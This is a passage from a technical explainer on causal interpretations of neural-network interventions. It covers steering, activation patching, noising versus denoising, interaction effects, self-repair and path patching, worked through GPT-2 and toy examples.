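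An experimenter who didn't know about the tilt might instead overwrite only Y₁ with its value from the input (1, 1). The neurons would then be 1.28 and 0.94, which the output function would decode as inputs of about 0.88 and 1.32. These add up to 2.20 rather than 2, so Z would stay at 0. This edit is a valid do-operation on Y₁, but it doesn't show that the hidden layer's record of X₁ has no effect on the output.

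In practice, researchers often combine this idea with patching and give an activation the component along some direction that it would have on another input. If h′ is the activation on the other input and w has length 1, the edited activation is

h + (h′ · w − h · w)w

With h = (3, 1), h′ = (1, 2) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the edit changes the component of h along w from 2.6 to 2.2, giving (2.76, 0.68). The component perpendicular to w stays at 1.8. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) class this edit as an interventional because it subtracts a value that the old mechanism computed. They add that one must change the network's basis before matching such directions to the variables of a simpler causal model. After that change, the edit is a hard intervention on the coordinate along w.

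Two logic circuits in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrate a less obvious consequence of choosing new variables. Both circuits take two pairs of inputs, each input 0 or 1, and check whether the values are equal in both pairs or in neither. In the first circuit, B₁ records whether the first pair's values are equal, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and the output compares B₁ with B₂. In the second circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair's values are equal, D₂ already holds the final answer, and the output copies D₂. The second circuit translates into the first if one keeps D₁ as B₁ and computes B₂ by comparing D₁ with D₂.

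B₁ and D₁ have the same value on every ordinary input. But setting D₁ never affects the output, because D₂ stays as it was, while flipping B₁ always changes the output, because B₂ stays as it was. The effect of changing the record of the first pair therefore depends on which other variables the experimenter holds fixed, as it did with the two ways of removing u.

The theorem places few limits on the new variables. Geiger and colleagues allow translations other than rotations, in case a network encodes something in a way that no direction captures. They treat the claim that a particular set of variables is useful as an empirical hypothesis. The algebra can't show whether a variable found this way stands for a concept.

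### More features than dimensions

A bijection needs as many new coordinates as old ones, but researchers often look for more features than an activation has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, has an encoder that turns an activation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and a decoder that turns the list back into an activation.

Adding a third direction, v = (0, 1), to the plane from the earlier example shows the difficulty. Since w = 0.6u + 0.8v, the component along w always equals 0.6 times the component along u plus 0.8 times the component along v. If the components along u and v are both 0, the component along w must also be 0. Three separate variables could be set to 0, 0 and 1, but no vector in the plane has those components along u, v and w.

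The activation h no longer determines the amounts of u, v and w that add up to it. For example, (3, 1) is both 3u + v and 2.25u + 1.25w. Setting the amount of w to zero would change nothing under the first description and would give (2.25, 0) under the second. No change of basis can fix this, because a plane has only two independent coordinates. A researcher can still pick two of the three directions and edit those as separate variables, but the third will change along with them.

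Geiger and colleagues suggest that a sparse autoencoder with perfect reconstruction could count as a bijective translation, but point out that real ones always have some reconstruction error and so are approximate at best. Even with perfect reconstruction, there is a problem when there are more features than dimensions. An encoder that lists the components along u, v and w loses no information, since the first two are enough to recover h exactly. Yet no activation has the list (0, 0, 1). If someone sets a feature and produces such a list, the decoder will still return an activation, but encoding that activation will give a different list. The edit has then changed features it was supposed to leave alone, or failed to set the intended one.

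### One input or many

On a single fixed input, every edit to an activation h has the same effect as some do-operation, because the experimenter could have set h directly to the value it has after the edit. If an input gives h = (3, 1), adding (2, 0) has the same effect as setting h to (5, 1). If another input gives h = (−1, 4), the same addition is equivalent to setting h to (1, 4).

A steering result on one prompt shows exactly what the network would have produced if the activation h had taken a particular value. An average over many prompts is not the effect of setting h to any one value, because the inserted value differs for each prompt and depends on what the network would have computed without the edit.

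Patching can also insert different values on different prompts, because researchers usually pair each prompt with its own partner. But choosing the partner fixes the value. An activation recorded on the Eiffel Tower prompt is the same vector whether the experimenter inserts it into a prompt about the Colosseum or one about the Louvre. Adding a steering vector, by contrast, produces an activation that depends on the prompt receiving it.

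Whether steering counts as a soft intervention or only as an interventional depends on how one describes it. Suppose the component's old mechanism is f. "Add (2, 0) to whatever this component computes" is an interventional. "Compute f of the inputs and add (2, 0)" is a soft intervention, because it specifies a complete new function, even though that function contains f. The second kind of description is common in statistics. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) lists shifts among stochastic and soft interventions, along with modified treatment policies, which base a patient's treatment on the treatment the patient would otherwise have received. Asiaee likewise classes replacing the computation of a group of neurons with an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) as soft.

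The two versions produce the same network when steering is the only edit, but they can differ when a researcher combines edits. Suppose f gives (3, 1) on some input, and a researcher patches h to (0, 0) and then steers. The interventional version adds the vector to the patched value and gives (2, 0). The soft intervention replaces the patch with f plus the vector and gives (5, 1). A report on combined edits therefore has to specify which version the code implemented and the order of the edits.

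One can also turn steering into a do-operation by adding a variable to the model. Let s be a switch that is 0 or 1, and let the component compute f + s × (2, 0). Turning on the steering is then do(s = 1), which leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) represents soft interventions in a similar way, by adding an input node for each variable they target. With the switch included, a steering experiment supports the causal claim that adding this vector changes the output by a certain amount. The experiment doesn't identify a value of h that has this effect on every input.

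### Common edits and their classes

In the table below, the variables are the outputs of components such as neurons, attention heads and layers. The last column shows when each edit is a do-operation, which in some cases requires choosing different variables. Ablation means disabling a component, usually by replacing its output with something uninformative.

| Edit | What replaces the old mechanism | Class | When it is a do-operation |
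|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The value from a chosen run on another input | Hard | Always |
| Resampling ablation | The value from a run on a randomly drawn input | Hard, with a random constant | In each run |
| Zero or mean ablation | Zero, or an average over a set of inputs | Hard | Always |
| Adding noise | The old value plus random noise | Interventional | On one input, once the noise is drawn |
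| Steering with a fixed vector | The old value plus the vector | Interventional, or soft if the new mechanism spells out the old one | On one input, or if the variable is a switch for the steering |
| Removing one direction | The old value minus its component along the direction | Interventional | If the component along that direction is a variable |
| Removing several directions | The old value minus its component along each direction in turn | Interventional | If the directions are perpendicular; if they are only linearly independent, the edit must set their amounts in a shared basis |
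| Patching along a direction | The old value with one component taken from another run | Interventional | If the component along that direction is a variable |
| Edge edit | The receiving component's old function, with one of its inputs fixed | Interventional | If the signal along that connection is a variable |
| Weight edit | The same kind of function with different weights | Soft, or interventional if defined as a change to the old weights | If the weights are variables |
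| Deleting a layer | Zero in place of the update the layer adds to the residual stream | Hard | If the layer's update is a variable |
| Replacing a layer | Another function | Soft | Only if the new function is constant |
| Reordering or rewiring layers | Functions with different inputs from before | Graph-modifying | Not as an edit to these variables |

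## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching sets an activation to a fixed value, so it is always a do-operation on that activation. Its effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the toy network, setting component M may or may not change the output, depending on the value of the bypass B. Researchers patch in two directions, and each direction puts the bypass in a different state.

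### Noising and denoising

Both procedures need a clean and a corrupted input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a language model completes with "Rome" and "Paris". In a study of how the model arrives at "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is the clean input and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. A suitable score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

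To noise a component M:

1. Run the network on the clean input and record the score.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save M's activation.
3. Run it on the clean input again, overwriting M with the saved activation.
4. Subtract the new score from the clean score.

To denoise M:

1. Run the network on the corrupted input and record the score.
2. Run it on the clean input and save M's activation.
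3. Run it on the corrupted input again, overwriting M with the saved activation.
4. Subtract the corrupted score from the new score.

In noising, the inserted activation can come from an ordinary run on another prompt instead of being random noise. Either procedure can detect only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them can't locate the parts of the model that recognise English. To find those parts, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

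### Two indirect effects and an interaction

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out the estimand of each procedure, the exact quantity it estimates. Its terms come from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Here the mediator is M, and the rest of the effect passes through the bypass.

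Let Y(b, m) be the score when the network runs on input b while M has the value it takes on input m. The two inputs give four combinations. Suppose the scores are:

| | M clean | M corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | 4 | 1 |
| Bypass corrupted | −2 | −3 |

The total effect (TE) compares the two unedited runs. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the result of noising, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the result of denoising:

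TE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 4 − (−3) = 7

NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) = 4 − 1 = 3

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = −2 − (−3) = 1

The interaction term (INT) uses all four scores:

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 4 − 1 + 2 − 3 = 2

The first two terms are the NIE, and the last two are the PIE with its sign reversed. So INT = NIE − PIE, which gives

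NIE = PIE + INT

INT therefore measures how much the effect of M depends on the state of the bypass. The pure direct effect (PDE) is Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted), the change in the score when only the bypass goes from corrupted to clean. In the example, the PDE is 4, and the total effect is TE = PIE + PDE + INT = 1 + 4 + 2 = 7.

The name "natural indirect effect" (NIE) has two meanings. Pearl introduced it in 2001 for the effect of the mediator when everything else stays at its baseline, which in activation patching is the denoising result. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and reserves "natural indirect effect" for the noising result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt VanderWeele's usage because most patching studies use noising. Two papers that report an NIE may therefore use different formulas.

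The word "pure" can also mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows only through the component, and the NIE as that effect plus an interaction. But the bypass is still part of the experiment in denoising, which holds it at its corrupted value just as noising holds it at its clean value. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns the old NIE into the new PIE with its sign reversed and leaves INT unchanged. The NIE is the effect of M with the bypass clean and the PIE is its effect with the bypass corrupted, so there is no more reason to call one M's real effect than the other.

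### Necessary and sufficient

In the toy network, let x = 1 be the clean input and x = 0 the corrupted one.

| | Y = M × B | Y = the larger |
|---|---|---|
| Output after noising M (M = 0, B = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Output after denoising M (M = 1, B = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| NIE (noising effect) | 1 | 0 |
| PIE (denoising effect) | 0 | 1 |
| INT | 1 | −1 |
| TE | 1 | 1 |

The product M × B is an AND gate, so noising M breaks the behaviour, but denoising M can't restore it while B is corrupted. The maximum of M and B is an OR gate, so noising M changes nothing because B is enough, and denoising M fully restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two gates to show why researchers who patch one component at a time should noise if they expect AND gates and denoise if they expect OR gates.

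They describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. Neither property implies the other, since M is necessary but not sufficient in the AND network, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR network.

The figures in the table aren't shares of the total effect either. B has the same effects as M, so the two NIEs add up to 2 in the AND network and 0 in the OR network, while the total effect is 1 in both. For the same reason, fully restoring a behaviour by denoising one component doesn't show that only that component can restore it. In the OR network, denoising B works just as well as denoising M. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an edit that changes how often a model refuses shows that editing there has an effect, but not that the edited place is *the* refusal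 mechanism.

Denoising can also miss important components when they act in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words, but denoising finds only the neuron. Patching the head restores "Nobel" but not "Peace". The neuron's clean activation already includes everything the earlier parts computed, so patching it restores the behaviour even though the model normally needs the head.

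A patch can appear to restore the right answer when it has only damaged the model. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that disrupts the model indiscriminately will lower that probability, which raises the difference between the right and wrong logits even if the model is no closer to the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

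### What makes the interaction large or small

In a transformer, M and its bypass add their outputs to the same residual stream. Suppose the stream is a single number z = M + B, where B is the bypass's output, and that going from the corrupted to the clean input raises M from 0 to 1 and B from 0 to 2. If the score is 3z, noising and denoising M both change it by 3, so INT is 0. If the score is z², noising gives 3² − 2² = 5 and denoising gives 1² − 0² = 1, so INT is 4.

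The difference between the two cases is curvature. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in M and in the bypass between the two inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that when the score is a smooth function of the stream, INT equals δ_M times δ_B times the function's average second derivative over the region between the four runs. In the example, that is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. For vectors, the second derivative becomes a matrix, and the result gives an upper bound:

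|INT| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the region)

The interaction is zero if M or the bypass doesn't change between the inputs, or if their effects on the score are additive. When the whole residual stream after a layer is patched, no path bypasses the patch, so noising and denoising both give the total effect.

The choice of score also matters, because a nonlinear score can create an interaction even if M and the bypass contribute independently. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose logits are equal on the corrupted input, and M and the bypass each add 2 to the logit difference on the clean input. On the logit scale, the NIE and the PIE are both 2, and there is no interaction. On the probability scale, the right answer has a probability of 0.50 with neither contribution, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the PIE is 0.38, the NIE is 0.10, and INT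 is −0.28. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is a roughly linear function of the residual stream.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters in practice. They patched each attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 heads, on five combinations of task and corruption. They ranked the heads by average NIE and by average PIE, then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they match and near 0 when they are unrelated. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996. It was 0.603 on a gender bias task and 0.513 on a task in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. They also tested larger GPT-2 models and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The lowest correlation they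 report is 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on the year task.

One task allows a more controlled comparison because it was run with two kinds of corruption. The model reads a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.919. When the corrupted prompt replaced them with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The bound explains the direction of this change, since M and the bypass change less when the prompts are more similar.

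Using similar prompts also changes what patching measures. Both of the swapped prompts contain a repeated name, so patching between them can't reveal the heads that detect the repetition. The circuit's four induction heads help with that detection. Under noising, all four rank outside the top 26 with swapped names, but one ranks second with three unrelated names.

The interaction is mostly absent from Tracr models, which researchers use to check their methods. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer, so researchers know in advance what each component does. It gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 such models from a benchmark collection, and in 99 of them it was effectively zero for every component and input pair. A search method that uses only noising,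 or only denoising, could therefore do well on these models and still miss components in a trained network.

### Individual heads in GPT-2

In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 heads. Early heads detect that a name occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from that name. The name movers then copy a name to the output. Two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong answer. In that study, a group of backup name movers became important only after the researchers ablated the main ones.

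Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, and the score was the logit difference. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
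| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head but only the twelfth largest noising effect. For L9H6, the direction of patching changes even the sign of the effect: inserting its clean activation into the corrupted run improves the score, but so does removing that activation from the clean run. A statement such as "this head helps the model name the indirect object" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state of the other heads.

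L8H6 shows the opposite pattern, with the largest noising effect of all 144 heads and almost no average denoising effect. This is probably because its effect depends on other heads. The corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so an S-inhibition head like L8H6 can redirect the name movers in that prompt, but they have no "Mary" to copy. A ranking by PIE would exclude eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, so subtracting INT from the NIE doesn't produce a better measure of importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend reporting the interaction as a separate finding.

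An average can also hide variation across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Ablating several components at once

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then ablate a group of them to test a proposed circuit. The scores don't determine the outcome. For two components A and B, the effect of noising both is

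NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is their cross-interaction. Larger groups add a term for every subset of two or more components. The sign can be confusing, because it is the opposite of the sign of INT in the toy networks. In the AND network, noising M alone, B alone or both together costs 1 each time, so xINT is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR network it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The circuit ablation had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the discrepancy. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. These heads therefore have no single contribution, because their effect depends on whether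 the circuit is intact.

Joint effects can also be larger than the sum of the separate effects. On the year task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLPs with averages. Ablating the second MLP (MLP1) lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating the third (MLP2) lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The two MLPs overlap in function, so each matters more once the other is ablated.

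### Why a component that matters can show no effect

Mueller describes two ways that tests of single components miss redundant causes. One is overdetermination, where several causes are active at once and each is enough to produce the effect. In his example, taken from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one throw at a time makes both look irrelevant. The OR network behaves the same way under noising.

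In preemption, one cause keeps another from acting. Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. A small change to the toy network produces this case. Let M copy x, let B compute x × (1 − M), and let Y be the larger of M and B. On the input x = 1:

| Edit | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set M to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
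| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the first cause and miss the backup. This is true if the backup only partly replaces the original, because removing the original then still changes the output. In this network the replacement is complete, so noising single components finds neither M nor B. Denoising finds M but not B, because B is 0 in the clean run too and inserting its clean activation changes nothing. To find B with a single edit, one has to set it to 1 on the input x = 0, which makes the output 1, but B takes that value in neither unedited run. Preemption can be distinguished from overdetermination by checking B's activation when M is removed, since B changes in preemption but is already 1 in the ordinary OR network.

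Mueller therefore recommends both removing activations where they are present and inserting them where they are absent. Some redundancy will show up only when researchers ablate components together, and they can't try every combination. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, not counting larger groups. In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of different components in these models usually add up, with each remaining visible. The two overlapping MLPs on the year task fit this pattern, since removing either one alone still had an effect.

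Noising can also miss a component that isn't redundant. Changing component A may change B, and changing B may change the output, even though changing A leaves the output as it was. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived had there been no boulder. If the output depends on B, it is guaranteed to depend on A when every route from A to the output passes through B and A can bring about every value of B, but single neurons and heads seldom meet these conditions.

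One remedy is to measure the effect on an intermediate variable instead of the output. An earlier study traced how Pythia-70M, a small research model, continues numbered lists. It kept only components that affected the final prediction, and its diagram showed a layer-3 feature for continuing sequences with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain leading from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The new search also found a feature for bracketed citations, which may have reflected the sample of text more than how the model counts.

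### Self-repair

Language models compensate for many ablations without any extra training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

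They expected the effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation should remove the direct effect and also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some later MLPs that normally push the top answer down also did so less. Training never randomly switched off parts of the network, so the model hadn't learned to compensate by practicing with missing parts.

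Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same phenomenon by ablating single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the logit rose after the ablation.

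Part of the repair after a head is removed, possibly 30%, has been attributed to a rescaling step. Before converting the residual stream to logits, the network divides it by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to scale everything else up by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

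Self-repair doesn't violate modularity, the assumption that an intervention leaves all other mechanisms as they were. Rushing and Nanda describe later components as changing their behaviour, which is true of their outputs. But every weight after the ablated head is the same, so each later component applies the same function to a different input. The rescaling step still divides by the length of the stream, and in the preemption network B still computes x × (1 − M). McGrath and colleagues likewise treat their ablations as do-operations. Retraining the network after the ablation would violate modularity, because it would change the later weights.

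The ablation is therefore a valid do-operation, and a small result correctly measures the effect of setting that activation. But it doesn't follow that the component has no role. Similarly, opening a window in winter may leave a room's temperature unchanged because a thermostat turns up the heating to replace the heat escaping through the window.

More recent work suggests that much of what looks like repair may be the ordinary operation of later layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, examined seven families of open models without ablating anything. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. When they scaled a layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's reversal grew or shrank almost in proportion. If a layer adds 1 to a logit and the next layer subtracts 30%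 of that, removing the first layer lowers the logit by only 0.7. Rushing and Nanda's formula would count the missing 0.3 as self-repair, even though the second layer still subtracts 30% of whatever the first layer adds.

Later layers subtracting less can't account for all compensation. When Patrawala and colleagues completely removed a layer's contribution, the next layer sometimes added to the residual stream in the direction of the missing contribution. They caution that this may be a separate mechanism.

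A gap between noising and denoising also doesn't prove that a backup exists. Four of the backup name movers in GPT-2 behave like the main ones, and all four have negative INT, as expected of redundant heads. Yet when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the main name movers, three of the four had about the same effect as before, while the effect of another backup head, with an INT close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Ablating the suspected partners together is a more direct test of redundancy than the sign of INT.

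A head's direct effect is what it contributes to the output without any compensation by later components. Measuring it requires a different edit, which changes what the head sends directly to the output while the components in between still receive its original activation.

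## Can an edit act on a single connection?

Setting an activation changes what every later component receives from it. Measuring a head's direct effect requires an edge edit, which changes what one receiver gets from a sender while the other receivers still get the original value.

### A separate copy for each receiver

The earlier example of two effects that cancel shows why this edit isn't a do-operation on the sender. There, B copies A and Y is 1 exactly when the two differ, so setting A to 0 or to 1 gives Y = 0. If A is 1 but B computes its value as if A were 0, then B is 0, Y still receives A = 1, and the output is 1. No setting of A produces that output. In these variables the edit is an intervention on the receiver, since it keeps B's function but fixes one of its inputs.

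The edit becomes a do-operation if each connection has its own variable that copies the sender:

A₁ = A, A₂ = A, B = A₁, Y = 1 if A₂ and B differ, otherwise 0

Ordinary runs give the same values as before. The edge edit is now do(A₁ = 0), which replaces one copying mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The new variables correspond to something real in a network, because we can change the code that passes A to B without changing the code that passes A to Y.

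Here, setting B to 0 would have had the same effect, because A is B's only input. A transformer component has many inputs, and setting its output overrides all of them, whereas an edge edit changes only one.

Statisticians have a matching concept called an edge intervention. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, define it as an intervention that assigns values to arrows, so that two arrows leaving the same variable can carry different values. If all the arrows leaving a variable carry the same value, the edge intervention is equivalent to an ordinary do-operation. They advise using the concept only where someone could, at least in principle, deliver one part of a treatment without the rest. For example, if smoking affects the heart only through nicotine, switching to nicotine-free cigarettes would have the same effect on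 the heart as not smoking, but would leave smoking's other effects in place.

### Effects along chosen paths

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting "headache" to zero doesn't answer this, because people also get headaches for other reasons. The manufacturer plans to remove only the drug's influence on headaches, and the do-operator can't express that with the variables in the model. Pearl notes that one could add a variable for "the effect of treatment on headache" and set it to zero, but he considers this an unnatural way to model the problem. Adding such a variable is more natural for a neural network, where the signal along a connection is a number that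 a researcher can overwrite.

Pearl's solution is the path-specific effect. One selects some of the paths from X to Y and changes X from a reference value to a new one. Arrows on the selected paths transmit the change, while every other arrow transmits the value its source had under the reference. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, describe the second part as excluding an arrow by fixing the value of its parent. Suppose

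Z = X, W = X + 2Z, Y = (1 + Z) × W

Changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 6. To find the effect along X → Z → W → Y alone, we pass W the new value Z = 1 but keep its direct input from X at 0, so W = 2. The arrow from Z to Y isn't on the path, so Y uses the old value Z = 0, which gives Y = (1 + 0) × 2 = 2. The effect along this path is 2, out of a total effect of 6.

### The recanting witness

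In that calculation, Z had its new value for W and its old value for Y. A variable like Z, which lies both on the path of interest and on a route that leaves it, is called a recanting witness. The name compares it to a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Avin and colleagues proved that in a graph with independent exogenous influences and no hidden variables, the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if it has no recanting witness.

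Two imaginary populations can give identical trial results but differ in the effect along a single path. In both, W copies Z, and Y is 1 exactly when W and Z differ. Without treatment, Z is 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. The treatment never changes Z in the first population and reverses it for everyone in the second. In a randomised trial on either population, half of each group has Z = 1 and everybody has Y = 0. Trials that set Z or W directly can't distinguish the populations either. But the effect along treatment → Z → W → Y is 0 for everyone in the first population and 1 for everyone in the second, because it depends on whether the treatment changes each person's Z, which these trials don't show.

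Distinguishing them requires both values of Z for the same person. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, observes that this would mean testing the same people twice, which is rarely feasible. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception, since an experimenter may be able to establish both responses of the same gate. A trained network is similar because a researcher can run it on both inputs, save both values of Z, and then supply one to W and the other to Y.

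An edge intervention on the treatment is less demanding than a path-specific effect, because the experimenter sets the variable that takes conflicting values. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) notes that data always determine the response to such an intervention if the model's exogenous influences are independent across variables. A trial on people generally can't test that assumption, because it covers responses under conflicting treatments.

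Statisticians are still working around the recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a treatment whose effect can take four paths, and notes that the effects along two of them still can't be identified without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) targets an effect that is easier to identify, the effect through a mediator while the witness keeps the value it has under treatment. Every part of the model then uses the same value of the witness. The method also uses proxy variables to handle unmeasured confounding.

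Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component of a transformer, since the stream that feeds a component also continues past it. They see this as a reason to suspect that noising doesn't isolate a component's own effect. The usual statistical obstacle is absent in a network, though, because the saved activation supplies the value that a trial couldn't. The component and its bypass still interact, and better measurement wouldn't remove that interaction.

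### Path patching

The study that found GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), introduced path patching to measure how one attention head affects another. For a sender and a receiver, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations of all the heads.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's altered activation, while holding every other head at its original activation. Record what the receiver would have computed from its inputs.
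3. Run it on the original prompt again, set the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the output.

The second run blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. MLPs and normalisation steps still respond to changes in their inputs, so the result includes any influence that travels through an MLP. An "edge" between two heads in this procedure therefore covers several routes. In the third run, everything after the receiver can respond to its new value.

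Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network as a tree, copying each component so that every copy has only one receiver. Take a residual network with two layers, f₀ and f₁:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path. The tree gives each appearance its own variable:

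G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Setting only x₃ to another input edits the path that runs through f₀ and then f₁, and in the tree this is an ordinary do-operation on x₃. For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its own. The output on x = 1 is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting x₃ to 0 gives 1² + 2 + 1 = 4, whereas overwriting f₀'s output with 0 for all its receivers gives 1² + 0 + 1 = 2.

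Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use these edits to test hypotheses about which paths matter. They keep the original input on the paths in the hypothesis, supply a single different input to all the other paths, and check whether the output stays the same. One test concerned induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". In the standard account, an early head marks each position with the token before it, and a later induction head uses those marks to find the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it.

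They tested this account on a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A hypothesis scores 100% if patching all the supposedly unimportant paths leaves the loss (the prediction error) unchanged on every example, and 0% if it does no better than the hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter. The simplest version of the standard account scored 28.2%. Adding paths for information that other early heads carry from the same or nearby tokens raised the score to 55.2%. They then found that one induction head also makes tokens more likely merely because they appeared earlier, and adding the paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. The standard account describes a real mechanism, but it leaves out much of what these heads do.

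A hypothesis can score high and still leave out paths that matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components whose majority vote determines an output. If there are five, a hypothesis that includes any three gets a perfect score, because the other two can't change the result. The score also applies only to the inputs tested.

### Pruning edges automatically

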